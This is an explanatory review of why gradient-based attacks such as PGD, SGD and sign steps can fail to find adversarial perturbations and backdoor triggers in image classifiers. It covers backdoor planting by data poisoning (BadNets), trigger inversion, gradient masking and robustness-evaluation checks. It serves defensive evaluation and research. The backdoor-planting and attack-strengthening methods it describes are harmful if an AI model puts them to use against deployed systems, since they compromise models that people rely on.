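# Why stochastic gradient descent can fail to find adversarial and backdoor perturbations

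## What is being searched for, and how does gradient descent search for it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The standard target is an image classifier, a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Adding a faint pattern to a photograph can change the top-scoring label even when a person cannot tell the two pictures apart. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, records adversarial examples against linear spam filters as early as 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently began to search for adversarial examples with gradients, the method that made them a problem for neural networks.

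The added pattern is the perturbation, written δ, and a size limit ε usually keeps it small. The most common limit uses the max norm, or $\ell_\infty$ norm, and lets each pixel change by at most ε. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

A universal perturbation is a single δ meant to cause errors on many inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) defined it as a pattern within the size limit that changes the network's label on at least a chosen share of natural images. They computed one for each of six well-known image networks, using 10,000 training photographs and letting no pixel value change by more than 10 (the largest value in a typical image is about 250). Each pattern changed the label on between 78% and 94% of 50,000 photographs that were not used to compute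 it. This is useful to an attacker because, once δ is computed, attacking a new image only requires adding δ to it.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has put into a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied the risk to customers who pay someone else to train a network or who download a finished one. They built a road-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed limits when the sign had a special sticker on it. A backdoored network can be as accurate as the best networks without a backdoor on the customer's own test images, so ordinary testing does not expose it.

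An attacker can plant a backdoor simply by stamping the trigger on some of the training images, changing their labels to the target label and training as usual. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues did this to four classifiers, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs on which the trigger has its intended effect, was at least 97% for all four, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. Triggers can also be imperceptible to people, as in the WaNet attack described in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025).

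Networks without a planted backdoor can also have something close to a trigger. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that their universal perturbations made networks assign most images to a few dominant labels, even though they had not targeted any particular label. A pattern that works like a trigger although nobody planted it is called a natural trigger.

### Who does the searching

Both attackers and defenders search for adversarial examples and universal perturbations. In a white-box attack, the searcher knows everything about the model, including its weights. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet. Defenders also run the search during training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) look for a damaging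 δ for each training image, then adjust the weights so that the network labels the perturbed image correctly. The value of this method, called adversarial training, depends on the quality of the search.

Usually the defender is the one who searches for a trigger, since whoever planted it already has it. Reconstructing a possible trigger from a model by optimisation is called trigger inversion. In the usual setting, described in *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), the defender has full access to the model and a small set of clean inputs, but does not know whether the model has a backdoor, which label it leads to or what the trigger looks like. Wang and colleagues therefore treat each label in turn as the possible target and look for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to all other images. If one label needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, they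 flag the model. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, the full procedure took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Zhu and colleagues report that inversion methods won 9 of the 11 rounds of TrojAI, a competition in detecting backdoored models.

### Three objectives

Each search optimises a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a network with weights θ gives little probability to label y on input x. Training lowers the loss by changing θ, while an attack keeps θ fixed and changes the input.

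For one image x with correct label y, Mądry and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

For a targeted attack one puts the wanted label in place of y and minimises instead.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had built their universal perturbations piece by piece, going from image to image and adding the smallest extra change that would fool the network on each. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, replaced this with a single objective, the average loss over N images that all receive the same δ:

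$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i).$$

For trigger inversion, let $x_i \oplus t$ stand for image $x_i$ with a candidate trigger t placed on it, $|t|$ for the trigger's size and $y^*$ for the label under suspicion. The defender solves, up to details that vary between methods,

$$\min_{t}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i \oplus t, y^*) + \lambda\,|t|.$$

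Wang and colleagues represent t by a mask, which fixes where the image changes, and a pattern, which fixes the new colours. The search now lowers the loss, because the defender wants the network to output $y^*$. Instead of a hard size limit, the term $\lambda|t|$ penalizes large triggers, and the weight λ sets the trade-off between a trigger that is small and one that works. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger keeps working on more than 99% of the clean images.

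### The update

The gradient of the loss with respect to δ is a list with one number per pixel, giving how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value goes up. Call it g. The plainest way to use it is to move every pixel in proportion to its entry:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \alpha\, g\big).$$

Here α is the step size (or learning rate) and Π is the projection, which returns δ to the allowed region after the step. Under the max norm, the projection clips δ, setting any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a second clipping keeps the pixels valid, which for 8-bit images means between 0 and 255.

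The alternative keeps only the direction in which each pixel should move and discards the amount:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g)\big).$$

Every pixel with a non-zero gradient now moves by exactly α before the projection. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) took a single such step with α = ε and named it the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many smaller steps and projects after each one. Despite its name, an untargeted PGD attack climbs the loss. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes a full run as starting from the original image or a random point near it, alternating steps and projections for a fixed number of rounds, and returning the best point found. Because a signed step has a fixed length, it can carry δ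 back and forth across the point where it should settle.

The search described so far is not stochastic when it targets one image and the network is deterministic. Backpropagation (the algorithm that also computes gradients for training) then gives the exact gradient of the objective, apart from rounding, and the only possible source of randomness is the starting point. If the model itself adds randomness when it runs, two gradients computed at the same point will differ.

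The objective for a universal perturbation or trigger averages over many images, so computing its exact gradient requires a pass through all of them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a batch of images at each step. Shafahi and colleagues used 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and computed each gradient from a batch of 128. An exact step would have taken about 39 times as much computation. The difference between the batch's gradient and the gradient of the full objective is called gradient noise. If the batches are drawn at random, this noise averages out to zero over many draws, but any single step may point somewhat in the wrong direction.

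A method can therefore be both SGD and PGD. When Shafahi and colleagues compare "SGD" with "PGD" on universal perturbations, both methods draw batches and project the perturbation, but SGD uses the raw gradient while PGD uses its sign.

### One step by hand

Take a linear classifier with four pixels as input. It multiplies them by the weights $w = (0.5, -1, 2, -0.5)$ and adds up the results. A positive score means label A and a negative one label B. The input $x = (0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4)$ belongs to A and gets the score

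$$0.4 - 0.3 + 0.4 - 0.2 = 0.3,$$

so the answer is right. With the usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ for an input from A, the gradient with respect to the pixels is −0.426 times w, or about (−0.21, 0.43, −0.85, 0.21). Its signs are (−, +, −, +).

Let ε and α both be 0.1. The sign step gives $x + \delta = (0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5)$, with the score

$$0.35 - 0.4 + 0.2 - 0.25 = -0.1.$$

The classifier now outputs B. The score fell by 0.4, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No δ within the limit can lower it further, because every pixel has already changed by the full ε in the direction that lowers the score.

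A raw-gradient step with the same α of 0.1 moves the pixels by only about (−0.02, 0.04, −0.09, 0.02). The score drops to 0.07, and the classifier still answers correctly. More raw steps, with clipping, would eventually reach the same corner as the sign step. The number of steps depends on the gradient's length, which shrinks as the classifier grows more confident. At a score of 10, the factor 0.426 would be 0.00005, while the sign step would be as long as before.

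With only four pixels, the change must be visible to shift the score enough, but real images have many more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if the weights have average magnitude m and there are n pixels, the sign step shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n while the change to each pixel stays the same size. For a 28-by-28 image with m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the shift is already 3.9. A random pattern of +0.1s and −0.1s shifts the score by zero on average, so adding random noise to an image rarely produces an adversarial example.

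Goodfellow and colleagues tried the sign step on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. With ε = 0.25, on pixels running from 0 to 1, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For such a model, the sign step is provably the worst perturbation in the box. This guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, but one step at the same ε still made a deeper digit classifier mislabel 89.4% of the test images. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly around their inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly and found it false. The networks were markedly less linear along the sign-step direction than along random ones. This nonlinearity is a reason to recompute the gradient after every small step.

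### When the search finds nothing

There may be no perturbation within the allowed limit that changes the classifier's answer. In the four-pixel example, if ε is 0.05, the score can drop by at most 0.2, which is too little to cancel 0.3. This bound follows from the sum of the weights, and it proves that the classifier is robust at that limit. For a deep network, a comparable proof would have to show that the loss stays small for every allowed δ. Formal verification methods can do this in some cases, but NIST describes them as limited by the amount of computation they need, poor scaling and the kinds of operation they support.

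The optimiser may also miss a perturbation that exists. The single raw-gradient step above missed one at ε = 0.1. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a full-sized CIFAR-10 network, 95.2% accurate on clean test images, with universal perturbations. They kept the maximum size and the kind of objective the same and changed only the optimiser. SGD's perturbation reduced accuracy to 42.56%, and PGD's reduced it to 13.79%. Sometimes the search finds a successful perturbation but the software doesn't return it. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last point of the run, even if it was harmless and an earlier one had fooled the model.

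Finally, the optimiser can work well and the search still fail, because the objective does not measure what the searcher wants. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper bound, so Shafahi and colleagues point out that a universal perturbation could raise the average loss by greatly increasing the loss on a single image. Suppose there are a hundred images and two labels, so that a loss above 0.69 means a wrong answer. A δ that pushes one image to a loss of 200 and leaves the others at 0.1 has an average loss of 2.1. A δ that fools the network on all hundred images, with a loss of 1.5 each, has a lower average of 1.5. Shafahi and colleagues cap each image's loss at a fixed value β. With β = 5, the averages become 0.15 and 1.5, so the δ that fools the network on every image now scores higher. The size penalty in trigger inversion can cause a related problem, because the smallest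 pattern that works may not be the one somebody planted.

An evaluator reports the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack, so an image counts as safe whether no successful perturbation exists or the search failed to find one. Anyone can confirm a successful δ by feeding the altered image to the model, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such δ exists. A weak attack therefore always makes the model look stronger than it is. On the CIFAR-10 network, an evaluator who ran only SGD would have reported about three times the accuracy measured under PGD.

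NIST describes a history of defences that passed weak tests on publication and later fell to stronger attacks. According to Pintor and colleagues, evaluations of 13 defences published after the field had agreed guidelines for testing still overstated their robustness; two of the evaluations had used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. They propose repeating the attack without the limit on perturbation size, which catches some of these failures. Without the limit, the attack may turn the image into any other image, including one from another class, so adversarial examples certainly exist. If the attack still finds none, the search has failed. An attack that passes this check can still miss the few perturbations that fit within a small ε.

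A backdoor detector can fail in the same way. If the optimiser misses the planted shortcut and returns a large pattern for the target label, that label no longer stands out from the others, and the defender accepts the model as clean.

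## Do local optima or misleading gradients stop the search for adversarial examples?

Local optima and misleading gradients hardly ever stop the search on an ordinary image classifier with no defence. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that was 92.3% accurate on clean images. With ε at 8/255 of the pixel range, a single step using the sign of the gradient cut its accuracy to 16%, and seven steps of PGD cut it to zero. The search is harder on networks trained or altered to resist it.

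A deep network's loss, as a function of the pixels, can have many local maxima, and a method that only climbs will stop at the first one it reaches. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by starting PGD from 20 random points in the box of allowed perturbations around one image and recording the loss at each step. The loss rose, levelled off quickly and ended at similar values in all 20 runs, especially on CIFAR-10. They then repeated the search from 100,000 random starts for five images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), and the final losses fell in a narrow band without outliers. This held for normally trained networks and for adversarially trained ones, whose losses were much lower.

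The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So there are many local maxima, and on these networks it makes little difference which one the search finds.

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much better maxima than PGD, though they concede that isolated higher maxima may exist. If one start in 10,000 led to such a maximum, their 100,000 independent starts would almost certainly have found it (the chance of missing it is about 1 in 22,000). If only one start in a million did, they would have had about a 90% chance of missing it. Runs that all get stuck on a flat stretch of the loss also end at similar values, so agreement between restarts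 is good evidence for the conjecture only if the gradients are sound.

Later attacks show roughly how much PGD misses. Sriramanan and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had trained against PGD. The network's accuracy was 53.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 49.4% under their strongest attack, so PGD missed adversarial examples for about 4% of the images.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tracks PGD step by step on three copies of a small clothing-image classifier, one trained normally and two trained adversarially with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Under attack, the normally trained copy classified none of 10,000 test images correctly. On all three copies, the average loss rose and then levelled off within 20 steps, as Mądry and colleagues had found. But Durgule recorded only one random start per image, so the study doesn't test their main claim, that different starts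 reach similar losses.

Durgule concludes that similar loss curves can accompany very different robustness, but the comparison mixes two attack strengths. The two adversarially trained networks ended with average losses of 0.388 and 0.440 under attacks with ε = 0.1, while their accuracies were 8% and 68% under attacks with ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the accuracies were 73% and 75%, so networks with similar losses were also similarly robust at that strength. Durgule's measurements of gradient direction are more useful here. They compare gradients at successive steps on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At the first step the average was 0.76 for the network trained with ε = 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained with ε = 0.2, so on the second network the first gradient is a poor guide to where the search should go next.

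### Proofs for random networks

Gradient steps provably find adversarial examples for some networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves this for networks with d inputs, one hidden layer and random weights. The network outputs a single number f(x), whose sign is the label. For inputs scaled to length √d, the paper shows that, with high probability, the magnitude of the output is at most some constant, the length of the gradient is at least some constant, and the gradient barely changes over distances much smaller than √d.

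The result follows from these facts. Let g be the gradient at x and Δ the most it can change within distance r. If f(x) is positive, moving a distance r against the gradient gives

$$f(x_{\text{new}}) \le f(x) - r\,(\|g\| - \Delta).$$

Suppose f(x) = 1, ‖g‖ = 1 and Δ = 0.5. Any r above 2 then makes the output negative and changes the label. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the input's length, √d, is about 55, and a perturbation just over 2 is less than 4% of that. These constants are illustrative, and those in the proof can be larger. The argument doesn't involve local optima because the function is nearly linear over the whole distance the search has to cover.

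The proof requires a hidden layer that is not exponentially wide in d. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri) extends the result to any fixed number of layers, for networks built from ReLUs (units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero). It also shows that the result fails if the number of layers grows fast enough with d, because a random network then computes nearly the same output for every input and has no adversarial examples.

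Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity of networks with random weights. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, by Wang, Ullah and colleagues, extends the one-step result to trained two-layer networks, provided training hardly moves the weights from their random starting values. For an input with $d$ values, the theorem needs a width of at least $d^{2.4}$, which is about 230 million hidden neurons for a CIFAR-10 image, and at most a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$, which is about 960 times that constant. With a constant of 1, no width meets both conditions until the input has around three million values. The theorem therefore describes a trend for very large inputs and gives little information about any particular classifier. In their experiments, networks also became more robust when the weights could move further from their starting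 values, where the theory no longer applies.

Wang and colleagues say that their result would also hold after adversarial training if the weights stay equally close to their starting values. Bubeck and colleagues note that there is no theoretical explanation yet for why networks trained against single-step attacks can resist those attacks but still be fooled by multi-step ones.

### Flat loss

The simplest way the search can fail is that the gradient vanishes. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. Cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the true label's probability. Its derivative is $p_y - 1$ with respect to the true label's logit and $p_j$ with respect to the logit of a rival label $j$, where $p_j$ is that label's probability.

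Suppose there are two labels and the true label's logit is 20 higher than the other's. The other label's probability is about $e^{-20}$, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the true label's logit, $p_y - 1$, should be about −2 × 10⁻⁹. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1 and the derivative becomes zero. The derivative with respect to the other logit stays nonzero, because the same format can represent a number as small as 2 × 10⁻⁹.

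Taking the sign of the gradient compensates for its small size, but can't restore the part lost to rounding. Suppose the true logit has gradient (3, −1) with respect to two pixels, and the rival logit has gradient (1, 1). The correct direction is the rival's gradient minus the true one's, (−2, 2), so a sign step of 0.1 moves the pixels by (−0.1, +0.1) and narrows the lead by 0.4. If the true label's part is rounded away, only (1, 1) remains. The sign step then moves both pixels up, which raises both logits by 0.2 and leaves the lead at 20. Once the lead passes about 104, the rival's probability also rounds to zero, so the gradient and its sign are zero and the perturbation stops changing.

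Defensive distillation is a defence that trains a network in a way that pushes its last layer into this saturated range. Pintor and colleagues found that the original attack left such a network 95% accurate on 100 test images. A PGD variant that normalises the gradient and adjusts its own step size, but still maximises the cross-entropy loss, left it 99% accurate. When they computed the attack from the logits instead, accuracy fell to 1%. Normalising the gradient helps when the gradient is tiny but intact. Another defence, which adds detectors for adversarial inputs, was 77% accurate against an attack without normalisation. With normalisation and 100 steps instead of 50, its accuracy fell to 1%.

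The remedy is to climb a loss that doesn't saturate. The margin loss is the best rival's logit minus the true label's:

$$\max_{j\ne y} z_j - z_y.$$

The margin loss is the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, so its derivatives on those two logits are +1 and −1 however large the lead is. But the loss still depends on the scale of the logits, and a defender can multiply every logit by 100 without changing any of the model's answers. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes this dependence by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. On a defence called Deep Neural Rejection, whose scores are often almost identical, that gap is close to zero and the DLR loss saturates. Pintor and colleagues reduced this defence's accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy, but only to 20% with DLR.

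### Gradient masking

Saturation is one form of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless for the search although adversarial examples exist. Training can produce gradient masking by accident. Sriramanan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples made with a single gradient-sign step. The network was 92.9% accurate on clean images and 96.9% accurate under the same kind of single-step attack, so the attack raised its accuracy. Under 20 steps of PGD, its accuracy was zero. Training had made the gradient for the first step misleading without making the network more robust. Accuracy that rises under attack is therefore a sign that something is wrong with the attack.

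A defence can also contain a component with no useful derivative. One defence, for example, compresses every image as a JPEG before classifying it. Its designers could not compute gradients through the compression, so they attacked the network without it and tested the resulting images on the full system. Pintor and colleagues measured 74% accuracy under that attack, on a version with an additional gradient-distorting layer. They then ran the compression normally in the forward pass but treated it as if it left the image unchanged when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 1%, because the substitute gradient, though inaccurate, still pointed in a useful enough direction.

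In a third case, the gradient exists and is exact, but the loss is so jagged that the gradient describes it only very close to the current image. This happens with the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. Averaging the loss over 2,000 randomly shifted copies of the image smooths it out. Combined with more steps and a corrected return value, averaging reduced the network's accuracy from 67% to 9%. Averaging also works against defences that randomise the input.

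### A first direction that leads to the wrong class

Even with perfect gradients, the search can head for a label that it cannot reach. A linear classifier with three labels is enough to show this. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use one with two inputs and the logits

$$z_1 = 0.3x_1 - 0.3x_2,\quad z_2 = x_1 - 0.01x_2,\quad z_3 = -0.25x_1 + 0.75x_2.$$

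At x = (−0.45, −0.8), the logits are 0.105, −0.442 and −0.488, so the model predicts label 1. Perturbations here can have a length of up to 0.6; at 0.4, the limit printed in the paper, none changes the label. The distance to each other label is the gap between its logit and label 1's, divided by the length of the difference between the two logits' gradients, which is how fast the gap closes. This distance is 0.547/0.758 = 0.72 for label 2 and 0.593/1.185 = 0.50 for label 3, so only label 3 is within the 0.6 limit.

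The margin loss depends only on the highest-scoring rival, label 2. The attack moves straight towards label 2 and stops at the edge of the allowed region with a gap of 0.09 left. Any small move from there lowers the loss, so this is a true local optimum, and more steps will not help. The cross-entropy gradient includes both rivals. With steps twice the allowed length, each followed by projection, the cross-entropy attack reaches label 3 on the second step.

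One remedy is to attack each rival label separately. In the example, a targeted attack on label 3 succeeds at once. The computation grows with the number of labels, which is a problem for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Another remedy is to restart from random points, in the hope that the reachable label is already the top rival at one of them. Croce and Hein, in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), say that most attacks gain from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness. But different starting points can produce nearly the same output from the network, and the runs then go the same way. Antoniou and colleagues describe a method that spends the first few steps pushing the output in a random direction, so that the runs begin from points where the network's outputs differ.

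Sriramanan and colleagues change the objective during the attack. They maximize a margin loss on the probabilities plus λ times the squared distance between the network's outputs on the perturbed and clean images. λ starts large, so any departure from the original output counts as progress, then falls steadily to zero, leaving only the margin loss. Their example is the function $1 - x(x-2)(x+1)^2$. Gradient ascent from x = −2 stops at a local maximum of 1 at x = −1, although the function reaches 5.85 near x = 1.37. Adding $(x+2)^2$ makes the slope positive at x = −1, so the search continues. By the time the extra term fades, the search is close enough to the higher maximum to converge to it.

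On ten defended CIFAR-10 networks, a single 100-step run of this attack lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 5.4 percentage points more than 100 steps of PGD did. Part of the gain comes from the margin loss and from a step size that shrinks during the run. Taking the worst result of five random restarts lowered accuracy by only another 0.1 to 0.4 points. Using the same computation to target the five highest-scoring rival labels lowered accuracy slightly more than the restarts did on every network. Restarts add little because the runs end at similar loss values, which fits what Mądry and colleagues saw. Changing the objective helps more because it changes the function that every run maximizes.

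Antoniou and colleagues use a simpler method, switching losses partway through the attack. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 25 defended networks, using cross-entropy for the first half and DLR for the second. This left accuracy lower than the better of the two losses alone, by an average of 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points on ImageNet. Switching between the margin loss and DLR gained almost nothing because the two are so similar. Their results also show that picking one loss in advance is risky. On one network, accuracy was 66.7% under cross-entropy and 60.4% under the margin loss, while on another, cross-entropy was the stronger attack by about a point.

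### AutoAttack

Since no single loss is best everywhere, evaluators usually run several attacks and count an image as safe only if all of them fail. The standard collection is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020 and which the public leaderboard RobustBench uses. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, break down its cost per image in passes through the network, counting forward and backward passes alike:

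| Part of AutoAttack | What it does | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | PGD that adapts its own step size, untargeted | 200 |
| APGD, DLR | The same method aimed at nine rival labels in turn | 1,800 |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine labels | 2,727 |
| Square | Random search without gradients | 5,000 |

The nine labels are those with the highest logits after the true one. As the three-label example shows, the label with the highest logit is not necessarily the nearest. Melamed and colleagues instead take the 100 highest-scoring rivals, estimate the distance to each by dividing its gap by its speed at the clean image, and attack the nearest nine. For two ImageNet pictures on which AutoAttack had failed, the labels that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

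In tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, APGD alone with this ordering succeeded on every image that AutoAttack had broken and on some that it had not, using about 1,900 passes instead of 9,727. The ordering relies on gradients at the clean image remaining informative some distance away. Melamed and colleagues support this with a proof for two-layer networks under strong assumptions about the data, and with measurements on trained models. Accuracy measured with AutoAttack is still an upper bound on true robustness, although usually a much tighter one than plain PGD gives.

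### Detecting a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues built six automatic checks to detect signs of failure in the attack itself. Two run before the attack on a sample of ten images. The first tests for gradients that are zero or cause an error. The second draws 100 points within 0.001 of the image and reports a problem if the loss there differs by 10% or more on average, a sign of jagged or random gradients.

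After the attack, the program flags any run that passed through an adversarial example but returned a harmless final point. It also flags any run whose best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps, and any example that fools a stand-in model but not the real one. If the attack fails and none of these flags explains why, the evaluator repeats the attack without the limit on perturbation size, as described earlier.

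They tried the checks on seven defences, using 100 test images for each, and fixed every problem the checks flagged. The table gives the remaining accuracy under each attack. "APGD" is again the PGD variant from AutoAttack.

| Defence | Main faults in the original attack | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturated loss | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
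| k-winners-take-all | Jagged loss, last point returned | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Random gradients, last point returned | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial-example detector | Tiny gradients, too few steps | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack on a stand-in model | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Too few steps, stuck in the rejection class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

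As controls they used an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Accuracy under PGD was 0% and 48%, and neither raised a flag.

Some attacks discarded adversarial examples they had already found because they returned the last point of the search instead of the best one. This happened for 23% of the images in the original attack on k-winners-take-all and 33% in the attack on the random transformations. A few lines of code that keep the best point so far fix the problem. AutoAttack has a related fault in that it returns the unchanged image when it finds no adversarial example, which spoils any test that then tries the output on a second model.

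Changing the loss and adapting the step size fixed some of these evaluations without anyone diagnosing what was wrong. Both versions of APGD failed badly on the JPEG defence because they had no usable gradient and had to attack a substitute. For the detector and for distillation, the outcome depended entirely on which loss the evaluator chose.

The seven defences are not evidence of how often evaluations go wrong, because Pintor and colleagues picked most of them knowing that the original results were mistaken. They also checked six more recent models, five of them from RobustBench. For each of five models, the attack without a size limit failed on two to five of the ten images tried, and for the sixth it failed on all ten. They conclude that the robustness figures for these models are unreliable.

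Accuracy has not collapsed under stronger attacks for at least one of the six. On a network by Carmon and colleagues, the unlimited attack had failed for three or four images out of ten, depending on the loss. Sriramanan and colleagues attacked a Carmon network within the usual size limit, and their best method lowered its accuracy from 61.9% under PGD to 59.6%. That method also follows gradients, so it could miss the same adversarial examples as PGD. As a partial safeguard, RobustBench marks an evaluation as suspect when accuracy is lower under the gradient-free Square attack than under the gradient-based attacks.

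## Why does the step size decide how much an attack finds?

If its steps are too short, an attack runs out of iterations before it reaches a useful perturbation, and if they are too long, it overshoots the best one. An example with a single pixel shows both problems.

Suppose an attack has to maximise $-|\delta-0.3|$, starting from δ = 0. The maximum is at 0.3, and the slope is +1 below it and −1 above it. If each step moves δ by 0.25 in the direction of the slope's sign, δ goes to 0.25, then 0.5, then back to 0.25, and keeps alternating between those two points. It never gets closer than 0.05 to the maximum. Steps of 0.01 would reach 0.3 after 30 steps, but an attack limited to ten steps would stop at 0.1.

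Halving the step each time takes δ through 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.28125 and 0.296875, and the error shrinks towards zero. But the steps 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on add up to only 0.5, so this search could not reach a peak at 0.6. Textbook schedules therefore use steps that shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit, such as $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$ at step t. An attack inside a box doesn't need an unlimited sum, because no pixel has to move more than 2ε. With a fixed step of ε/4, a common choice for PGD, a pixel takes four steps from the centre of the box to its edge and eight to cross it.

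### What taking the sign does to the step size

For pixel i with gradient $g_i$, the sign is the gradient divided by its own size, so

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\, g_i.$$

A sign step is a raw-gradient step in which each pixel has its own step size, $\alpha/|g_i|$. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to explain why sign-based attacks don't converge. The gradient approaches zero near a smooth peak, so the implied step size grows without limit where the search should be slowing down.

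The function $-(\delta-0.3)^2/2$ has such a peak, with slope 0.3 − δ. Sign steps of 0.25 produce the same cycle as before. At δ = 0.25 the slope is 0.05, so the implied step size is 0.25/0.05 = 5, and the step is five times the remaining distance. A raw-gradient step of fixed size α multiplies the error by 1 − α, so repeated steps converge on this function for any α between 0 and 2.

The usual convergence proof applies to concave functions, which never curve upwards. It shows that after T raw-gradient steps, with size $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$ at step t, the loss at the average of the points visited is within a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the maximum. The proof requires step sizes that never increase, and sign steps violate this condition.

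Shrinking α does not always restore convergence. Take two pixels and the objective

$$-|\delta_1-\delta_2| - 0.5\,|\delta_1+\delta_2|,$$

which has its peak at (0, 0). At the starting point (0.3, 0.1) the gradient is (−1.5, 0.5). Once the search crosses the line $\delta_1=\delta_2$, the gradient becomes (0.5, −1.5). In both cases a sign step raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum stays at 0.4. However the steps shrink, the search can't reach the peak unless a step happens to land exactly on the line. Raw-gradient steps lower the sum every time, because they preserve the difference between 1.5 and 0.5.

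Losing this guarantee matters less than it seems for image classifiers, because their loss is not concave anyway. In a network built from ReLUs, the logits are linear functions of the pixels within each of many small regions. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so within each region the loss is straight or curves upwards. Only the kinks between regions can bend it downwards. Tao, Dai and colleagues defend the assumption of concavity by noting that the box of allowed perturbations is small and that an adversarial example has a higher loss than the original image, but a loss can also rise while curving upwards. If a single linear region covered the whole box, some corner of the box would maximise the loss, and repeated sign steps reach corners quickly.

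### Cycles in real attacks

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that PGD often cycles on images it fails to break (*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*). They attacked 12 defended networks from RobustBench, with ε at 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They took up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4 from each unperturbed image.

This form of PGD uses no randomness and computes each δ only from the previous one. If δ returns to an earlier value, the attack will therefore repeat the same loop of points indefinitely. None of those points fooled the model, so more steps cannot find a successful attack. To avoid wasting them, the program stores a short numerical fingerprint of each δ and stops at the first repeat.

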